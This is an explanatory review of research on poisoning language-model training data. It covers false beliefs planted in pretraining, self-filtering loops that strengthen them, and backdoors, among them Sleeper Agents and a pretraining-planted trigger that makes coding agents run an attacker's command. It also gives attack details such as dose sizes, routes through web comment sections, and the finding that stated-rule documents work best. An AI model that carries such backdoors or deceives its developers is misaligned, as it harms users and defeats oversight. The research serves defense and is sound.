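# Planted false beliefs in language models that filter and train on their own data

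## How false beliefs are planted and how models come to judge their own data

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a large collection of it. Most of that text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can write. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a training collection to change what the trained model does, for example to make it repeat a false claim as fact. Developers also use language models to help prepare training data. These models grade web pages, answer practice questions, mark answers and write new text for later models to learn from. A model that has picked up a planted claim may therefore help choose what it, or its successor, learns next. Researchers want to know whether this process removes the claim, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it.

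### The stages of training

Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A much shorter stage, midtraining, continues this process on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another short stage trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

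In the supervised fine-tuning stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model generates its own answers, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing E[R(x)], the average reward R over texts x that the model generates. The reward may represent human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The order of stages varies. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

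Planted text could enter at any of these stages, but pretraining is the easiest for an outsider to reach. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, whereas companies often check their post-training data by hand. An attacker who did reach the post-training data could do more with it. The poisoning rate is the share of training text that an attacker planted. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

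Text on a web page must be crawled, extracted and filtered before a model trains on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often reader comments would get through, using stored copies of web pages to avoid disturbing live sites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplied together, these figures give 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. The filters grade whole documents, so they do not separate an article from the comments beneath it. Advertisements were not a viable route, because the crawlers do not save their text. The estimate is based on one openly documented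 pipeline, and the big commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

### Planted beliefs and backdoors

One of the false claims that Zhang and colleagues planted was that California is larger than Texas. They added it to the pretraining data as invented conversations in which an assistant gives the wrong answer, then post-trained the model on clean data. When asked, with no special wording, whether Texas has the greater area, their 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. (Texas covers about 269,000 and California about 164,000.) This is a planted belief, meaning a false claim that the model states or acts on for every user who raises the subject.

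A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) planted a harmless one in its French-English models for research, adding 25,600 English passages to the training data that switch to French after a sequence of three Latin words. The trained models write English as usual until the sequence appears, then switch to French. The largest model switched in 99% of test documents.

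Ordinary testing easily misses a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues planted one that made models produce gibberish, and without the trigger they could not tell the poisoned models' output from that of clean models. A planted belief is less hidden, but a tester has to think to ask about the right subject and know the answer from another source. Researchers can now study both backdoors and planted beliefs in public models. The Gaperon team also planted 130 entries of invented knowledge, and the pretraining data in *Apertus* (2025) include 50 harmless planted conversations, each appearing twice, and 15 documents on each of 100 fictional events.

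### What counts as a belief

"Belief" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about conviction or experience. A model believes a claim if it prefers the claim to a rival across different wordings and repeated samples, and if it also does so in other tasks that depend on the claim.

The most common test measures only which answer a model prefers. Zhang and colleagues took two answers to the same question, one favouring the planted claim and one favouring its rival, and checked which the model rated more probable, using wordings they had kept out of the planted text. Graf and colleagues used the same test for preferences between companies, and their clean models already chose the side the attacker would favour 51 to 57% of the time. The effect of poisoning should therefore be measured against a clean model's preference rather than an even split. Because the test is sensitive, a positive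 result can be modest. A model may assign a false answer a slightly higher probability than before and still never give it.

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) also tested whether a model uses a planted belief. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most n" as "less than n". Across eight sampled worked answers per test question, the strongly planted model followed the misreading about 92% of the time. It also did so when writing programs. In the first round of the strong run, all 431 programs that could be checked left out numbers equal to the limit. This is less surprising because the planting examples included such programs, but it shows that a false belief can affect a task that doesn't ask about it.

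### Where a model's judgment enters training

Developers cannot read trillions of tokens, so they use programs to select which documents to keep. The K2 Team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic classifiers and sorted them into quality tiers. Such classifiers are often small models trained on a larger model's grades. One grading prompt in *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, has a language model rate writing from 0 to 3 for spelling, grammar and general polish, so a well-written falsehood can get the top score. The grading prompt used for *Gaperon* included accuracy, but a model without a reference can only grade accuracy by what it has already learned.

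Such a filter can greatly change how common a given kind of text is. The Gaperon team hid 35 questions from three standard AI tests among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with several classifiers. One widely used classifier put every question from two of the tests in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make those questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Planted text that a filter ranked as highly would become more common by the same factor. When the model that grades the text will also train on the result, the practice is called self-filtering, which a later section covers.

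The model's second role is to label data. When a developer has many questions but no answers, the model can answer each question several times, and training then treats the most frequent answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, includes such majority voting among the ways to pick out probably correct reasoning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the method assumes correct reasoning tends to produce consistent answers. A firmly held false belief also tends to produce consistent answers, so majority voting can select a false answer as the pseudo-label.

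A model can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning by grading its own answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews this work and reports that rewards tied to the model's confidence tend to over-reward mistakes made with high confidence. A well-planted false belief would be a mistake of this kind.

Finally, models write the training text. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and the K2 Team left most of them unverified. For instance, two models from other developers wrote the solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems, and nobody compared those solutions with reference answers. The team reasons that a long solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that the few bad ones are ordinary noise. This is plausible for mistakes that vary between documents, but much less so for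 a mistake that the writing model makes every time the subject comes up.

Rewriting is a milder form of the same thing. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, an existing model rephrased 84 billion tokens of text that had scored low for educational value, turning it into textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs. A rewrite can discard the original wording but keep the claim. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their planted claims remained after rewriting. Some developers combine several roles. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), fine-tuned copies of a finished assistant judge and rewrite pretraining text for a smaller model.

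### A check that shares the error

In all four roles, a model that checks text against its own knowledge may share the error it is supposed to find. When the same parameters produce and evaluate answers, the mistakes in the two jobs tend to coincide, and Chen and colleagues call the result a self-confirming loop.

The experiment by Chauhan and colleagues shows how this can happen even when a computer does the checking. In each round, their model wrote a one-sentence task specification and a program to carry it out. The computer ran the program, and the output became the answer key. The model then attempted the task eight times from the specification alone. Training used the attempts that matched the key, leaving out tasks that the model got right every time or never. The computer ran the program correctly, but the program already contained the misreading of "at most", so the key did too.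 After three rounds, the model gave the true answer in no more than 3% of samples. When the key came from programs written by the original model, without the planted error, the figure was 23 to 58%. A developer would not normally have such a clean copy, and the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on what a more independent key can achieve.

An error shared by a model and its checker also distorts measurements of the model's error rate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines q as the share of a model's answers that are wrong and β as the share of those wrong answers that the checker accepts. A fraction qβ of all answers is then both wrong and approved. If training uses only corrections to rejected answers, these answers never produce a correction, and any error rate calculated from the checker's verdicts leaves them out. In a single training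 run on school mathematics, the checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true rate moved between 14 and 32%. The checker came from a different developer than the model, so a blind spot does not require shared parameters.

Self-checking could still expose a planted belief if the model gives the false answer only some of the time or knows other facts that contradict it, since comparing its answers could reveal the conflict. Chen and colleagues cite a method that improved a model's mathematics, science and coding using only unlabelled questions and the model's own verification of its solutions. Whether self-checking catches a planted claim therefore depends largely on how far the claim has changed the model's related beliefs. The poisoned model's answer about Texas is a bad sign because it included false areas that matched the claim, so a follow-up question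 about the size of each state might well have confirmed the error.

### Removal, persistence and amplification

Later training can remove a planted belief, replacing the false answer with the true one. It can also let the belief persist, perhaps weakened, or amplify it, making the false answer stronger or more frequent than before. Two of the runs by Chauhan and colleagues, one with strong planting and one with weak, contain examples of each outcome. The figures are the percentages of samples that gave the true answer, the planted answer and another wrong answer, in that order, after three rounds.

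| Source of the answer key | Strong planting | Weak planting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 3 / 92 / 6 | 5 / 75 / 20 |
| The model's own programs | 0 / 81 / 19 | 3 / 88 / 9 |
| Programs by the unplanted model | 58 / 26 / 15 | 29 / 55 / 16 |
| Own programs, no tasks on the planted subject | 2 / 91 / 7 | 4 / 71 / 26 |

With the unplanted model's key, the true answer replaced the planted one. After three more rounds of the strong run, the model gave the true answer 88% of the time and the planted one 3%. With the model's own key, the strongly planted belief persisted. It became somewhat less common, but only other wrong answers replaced it. The weakly planted belief rose from 75% to 88%. The researchers attributed this rise mainly to better counting, since a model that already misread the question now made fewer mistakes in working out the wrong answer, but a user would still see the planted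 answer more often.

In the weak run, shown in the bottom row of the table, the model gave the planted answer slightly less often even though it had trained on nothing relevant, and it gave the true answer no more often than before. Counting only planted answers would therefore make the false belief look partly corrected.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with a model that never saw the planted text. A belief can lose most of its strength and still meet that standard, and clean fine-tuning considerably shrank the effect in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Measuring amplification instead requires comparing the same model before and after the later training.

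No known experiment plants a false claim in pretraining text and then follows it through several rounds in which the model filters its own data. Graf and colleagues trace planted text from the web page to the fine-tuned model, but not through later rounds of self-training. Chauhan and colleagues run the self-training rounds, but on a belief planted by fine-tuning. Combining their results requires assuming that a belief planted during pretraining behaves like one planted by fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues expect that a model that learns something during pretraining may behave quite differently from one that learns it afterwards.

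## False claims planted in pretraining and tested after clean fine-tuning

Pretraining a model costs much more than fine-tuning one, so early research on poisoning large language models focused on the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues were the first to plant text in pretraining data and then check whether it still affected the model after ordinary, clean post-training. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the code of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens sampled from OLMo's pretraining data. In the poisoned runs, the simulated attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, placed at random positions.

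In post-training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on public examples of helpful and safe answers, then applied preference training with the same data.

### A hundred planted comparisons

The planted beliefs were 100 comparisons. Fifty were factual, and the planted side was always false, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The other fifty compared rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers chose the planted side at random. For each comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with two answers each, one for the planted side and one for its rival. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the pretraining data with the planted answer and used the other ten as the test.

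The attack succeeds on a test question if the model assigns a higher probability to the planted answer than to the rival answer. The researchers report the increase in the success rate over a clean model of the same size.

After post-training, the poisoned models leaned towards the planted side on both facts and products. The charts plot the increase on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the poisoning caused reversals like the confident answer about Texas and California in only a minority of comparisons.

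On the other hand, all 100 comparisons shared the 0.1%, so if the researchers divided it evenly, each took up only about 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens. That still allows a lot of repetition. One of the planted exchanges is 18 words long, or roughly 25 tokens, and a million tokens would hold about 40,000 exchanges of that length.

The models were also weaker than fully trained ones. They trained on about 5% of the tokens in a full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the original. A model that has seen less text may have learned the true answer less firmly, which would make that answer easier to displace. All five sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models also had much less data per parameter. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the strength of the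 planted beliefs.

### Gibberish, leaked prompts and unsafe answers

The same study planted three backdoors, each in its own set of models. The first, the gibberish backdoor mentioned earlier, survived post-training almost intact, affecting up to 100% of answers when the trigger appeared. The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. It also survived, and in all but the smallest models it leaked more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did from a clean model.

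The third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did not measurably persist. Zhang and colleagues at first concluded that safety training had overwritten it. They revised this conclusion in the published version because the models could not reliably produce a coherent harmful answer even before safety training. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text. They may never have learned the behaviour properly, so the result is poor evidence that clean training removes what a model learned in pretraining.

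The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish backdoor, their most effective attack. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and it still persisted at 0.001%, or one planted token in every 100,000. This often-quoted figure applies to gibberish after a trigger. The study did not look for the lowest rate at which a false belief persists. (A later section, on outside references, takes up planted medical claims.)

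### Counting documents instead of percentages

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the amount of planted text needed grows with the dataset, which seems to protect the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with the gibberish backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of data. With three runs of each setup, they trained 72 models.

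At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. A second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, behaved the same way when the researchers added it by resuming pretraining on an existing model. They did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions. Later work did, such as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which the next section covers.

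Graf and colleagues tested whether the same holds for beliefs. They reused three of the product comparisons from the earlier study, such as Boeing over Airbus, and pretrained a separate set of models for each. They wrote 60 short exchanges per comparison, planted 40 and tested with the other 20. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the poisoning rates can be converted into amounts of text.

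The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, or 0.01% of its training data, and the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000, or 0.001%. Before fine-tuning, preference for the planted claims was 9.5 points above the clean baseline in the smaller model and 11.1 points above it in the larger one, even though the larger model had trained on eleven times as much clean text. With ten times as many planted tokens, the shifts were 18.6 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger one. The number of planted tokens predicts these results much better than their share of the training data does.

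This may not carry over to facts. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so more clean text adds nothing that competes with the planted behaviour. It probably also contains few direct comparisons of Boeing and Airbus. But it contains many statements about the height of Mount Everest, and a larger collection contains more of them. None of these experiments tests a false factual claim with different amounts of clean text.

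### How much clean training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish models after realistic post-training. In an appendix, they did try to remove the language-switching backdoor with clean examples, in which users asked questions in German and the assistant answered in English. After 2,000 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that had acquired the backdoor in pretraining almost never switched languages. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired it in fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30%.

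These examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. Less specific training worked more slowly. When the researchers planted a different backdoor at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with ordinary harmless examples, the success rate fell to near zero only after about 100,000 examples. Continued clean pretraining also weakened the language switch only gradually. The direct remedy for a false belief would be examples that state the true answer, but a developer can write those only after finding out which claim someone planted.

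The experiment by Graf and colleagues is closer to the normal situation, in which the developer does not know about the claim. They fine-tuned their models on general chat and safety examples from Olmo 3's training data and did no preference training afterwards. The table gives the percentage-point rise in the planted preference over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
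|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. For the largest model, planting 100 times as much text made almost no difference after fine-tuning. With only 20 test questions for each of three comparisons, a remaining shift of two or three points could be due to chance.

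The format of the planted text also mattered. The table shows results for text written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which is easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also planted the same content without speaker labels, so it looked more like an ordinary comment. Before fine-tuning, the unlabeled version worked nearly as well. After fine-tuning, it had no measurable effect in the largest model (−0.3 points).

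These results are hard to reconcile with the persistent beliefs that Zhang and colleagues reported in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The studies differ in their fine-tuning data, their planted claims and how fully each model size was trained, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. The evidence for fading with size also comes from small models fine-tuned with a single recipe, so it would be risky to extend the trend to models hundreds of times larger.

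Heavier post-training does not necessarily erase everything planted in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) planted descriptions of how AI systems behave, which concern disposition rather than fact. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens, with roughly 1% of the data consisting of synthetic documents about AI systems acting either well or badly in difficult situations. They then post-trained the models on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. In the test, a model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

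Before post-training, the model without planted documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples and 51% for the model trained on bad ones. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without planted documents chose it 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. But the model trained on bad examples now chose it less often than the model without planted documents, the opposite of what a developer would have predicted from testing only the base model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

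### What a preference test can miss

All the belief results above except those on AI behaviour come from comparing the probabilities of two answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined how well such a test predicts what a model does with a false fact. They trained eight existing models further on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

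In the direct test, the false capital scored higher than the true one 95.8 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picked one of eight cities based only on the model's answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models.

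Part of the gap could come from the design, since the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the gap already appeared in single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for clean models. A model can fail the direct test on almost every question and still use the true fact in most decisions. If this also applies to beliefs planted in pretraining, the modest shifts that Zhang and colleagues measured could have even smaller effects on a model's decisions.

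A pass-or-fail test can also miss damage, because it counts a fact as unharmed even if the model only barely prefers the true answer. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its preference had shrunk from 18.4 units of log probability per token to 0.15, almost a tie. Some models even wrote the false capital although the true one had scored higher. Later training on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions, so a developer who checked only the direct answers would have thought the repair was complete.

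Tian and Rizoiu found a related problem with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on these posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of these assertions were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. The models often repeated the false story without the false number, so testing only for the number would have missed it.

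These experiments took models that had already finished pretraining and trained them further on concentrated false text. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which used a similar method, found that answers changed abruptly rather than gradually. When the training text was fully poisoned, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Answers about concrete, frequently mentioned facts changed more than answers about specialised ones, which is surprising if one expects repetition in clean text to protect a fact. In pretraining from scratch, the planted text is mixed with at least a thousand times as much clean text, and the model is trained on both throughout. Results from continued training can therefore show what a false belief does once a model has it, but they are a poor guide to how much planted text a pretraining run would need.

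### Whether planted text reaches the training data

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text into the training data themselves, but an outsider would have to get it there through the web. Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% of the data was practical because an attacker could alter about 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site's regular data exports. They put Wikipedia's share of OLMo's pretraining data at 4.3%, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. Graf and colleagues give a much lower share for Dolma 3, 0.067% of documents, for which the same calculation yields about 0.004%.

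Comment sections appear to offer attackers more opportunity. The 0.13% estimated earlier is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen web page ends with the comment in the training data, so an attacker could reach 0.13% of documents only by trying every page. To place 250 documents, the number in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The filters offered little protection specific to planted comments, passing 5.5% of the pages that contained them and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments.

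This may overstate the danger for two reasons. First, the estimate includes every page with a comment section, but Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would succeed on roughly 0.03% of attempts. Second, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only a few percent as much text as the planted documents that made that backdoor work. It is unclear whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more.

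*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for real propaganda. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training data. The audit looked for articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in huge volumes. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly two billion items with each crawl.

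DFRLab cautions that text in Common Crawl may not end up in a training set, because developers remove duplicates and filter the archive before training. To look for signs that a model had trained on particular articles, the group gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, and checked whether it continued with the original text. DFRLab could not run this test on most Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

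Results for older material were mixed. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Articles from a pro-Chinese network never reached the archive because the network's pages load their text with scripts that the crawler does not run.

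DFRLab concludes from the failure with Reliable Russian News that being in the archive does not guarantee that a page is in the training data. That is true in general, but this test cannot establish it, because a model does not memorise every page it trains on. A model that does recite an article from its first sentence has almost certainly trained on a copy of it, but it may still answer correctly when asked whether the story is true. DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew the answers of future models, and it describes complete retraining as the only remedy for poisoned training data. The audit did not test either claim, and the fine-tuning results above suggest that some planted effects can be weakened without complete retraining.

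### Planting harmless claims on purpose

Outside researchers can rarely repeat a full commercial training run, so experiments on small or partly trained models leave much untested. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and test for them after all training is finished. The developers would know exactly what they had planted and how often, and could also use the backdoors to check whether detection methods work.

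Such tests do not need a separate pretraining run for each question. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed many experiments in a single run of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One of them repeated the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks. Both triggers worked in the experimental model but not in the ordinary version. Without the triggers, the experimental model's behaviour stayed much the same.

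Gaperon and Apertus, the public models with planted test material, already put part of the proposal into practice. But much of that material is invented knowledge, such as fictional events, that no other text contradicts, so a model can learn it without giving up anything it would otherwise have believed. To measure how a false belief displaces a true one, a developer would have to plant claims that ordinary text contradicts, such as a wrong height for a little-known hill, and test for both the true and the false answer before and after each stage of post-training.

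## Backdoors that survive clean training and grow under reinforcement learning

Further training on clean data may leave a planted behaviour in place, because the data almost never contain the backdoor's trigger. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, including planted behaviour when it succeeds.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the usual starting point for work on backdoors that survive safety training. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. They trained others to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a marker of real-world deployment. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning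 for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably. When the trigger was present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models behaved much like clean ones without it. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer exposed the backdoor.

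*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats this as a lower bound on the difficulty, because safety training failed even though the researchers knew the backdoor existed. But knowing a backdoor exists helps much less than knowing its trigger, and the adversarial prompts did not include the real trigger. Training on the trigger almost eliminated the language switch that Souly and colleagues had planted.

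The result also depends on details that seem minor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the hostile-phrase backdoor depended on the model, the optimization algorithm used to plant it, and whether the planting examples included written-out reasoning. Hubinger's team had found that such reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but in the replication it seemed to do the opposite. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly failed, while training the models to talk like pirates mostly worked, perhaps because the new style carried over to prompts containing the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it generally fails.

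Hubinger's team trained the behaviour into the models after pretraining, which requires access that an attacker who only publishes text on the web does not have. A backdoor planted in web text must also survive more training, as the model learns to hold a conversation, follow instructions and use tools. Zhang and colleagues contrasted *Sleeper Agents* with their own backdoor for unsafe answers, which did not persist, though it was a poor test.

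### From planted web text to an agent's actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested the harder case, using agents that carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that would let an attacker execute any program on the user's machine. The simulated attacker could only add text to the pretraining data and knew nothing about the later training.

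The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Roughly half a million short planted documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. All later training was clean. It consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers, then preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks.

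The researchers tested two triggers, each in separate models. One was ordinary text that the targeted users would include in their requests anyway, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything once the model was in use. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, such as a web page. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test prompts and sampled 32 responses to each. Their main measure counts the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of the 32 responses contains the planted command.

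The table's figures are percentages averaged over three training runs. The first four columns of figures show that measure at the end of each stage. The last column shows the share of individual responses that contained the command after all training.

| Trigger and parameters | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Individual responses, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
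| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Clean fine-tuning activated the planted behaviour here, whereas it weakened the planted beliefs in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues explain that the base models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test prompts, so the backdoor started to work only after fine-tuning taught them that format. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor. Preference training then changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered the backdoor's success rate by a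 few points at most.

The researchers count the best of 32 attempts because an attacker who can reach an agent many times needs only one success. The last column gives the risk from a single encounter with the trigger, which for the largest model is about one in two with the ordinary-text trigger and about one in 55 with the rare string. The rare-string hits were concentrated on a few prompts. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of them would have produced at least one hit in 32 samples, but only 10.5% did.

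Results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ended at 24 to 84%, while the 4-billion-parameter models were more consistent, at 88 to 97%. The planted text almost certainly caused the behaviour, because models trained without it never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests. Variants of the ordinary-text trigger that never appeared in the planted documents worked equally well.

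The backdoor also became stronger with model size, whereas the product preferences planted by Graf and colleagues faded more under fine-tuning in larger models. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same number of planted tokens. They suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That prediction extrapolates far beyond three small models, and it is especially uncertain because the experiment left out a midtraining stage that developers often add.

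The evidence on smaller doses is limited. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the final success rate was 20.0% when 0.1% of the tokens were planted, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. At the smallest of these doses, about 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 samples, and 0.07% of individual responses contained it. That dose was 2,500 documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 longer documents with which Souly and colleagues reliably planted gibberish. With 250 of their own short documents, Hu and colleagues had no successes at any of the three model sizes. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend on what they contain and on how much the behaviour must survive.

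### Text that states a rule and text that shows a behaviour

The figures above come from planted documents that state the rule in prose, as if describing how a system is supposed to work. Hu and colleagues also trained models on invented conversations in which an assistant runs the command after seeing the trigger. Most earlier pretraining attacks, including those by Zhang and colleagues, used demonstrations of this kind. In the largest model, the final success rate with the ordinary-text trigger was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for stated rules. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

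The researchers suggest that the reason may be that a demonstration teaches the model how to respond in a certain kind of conversation, and clean post-training consists largely of conversations that teach it to respond differently. A stated rule teaches the model that a certain situation calls for a certain action. Clean training on tool use teaches the model how to act but doesn't contradict this false rule, so the model can still apply it in a format that the planted documents never used.

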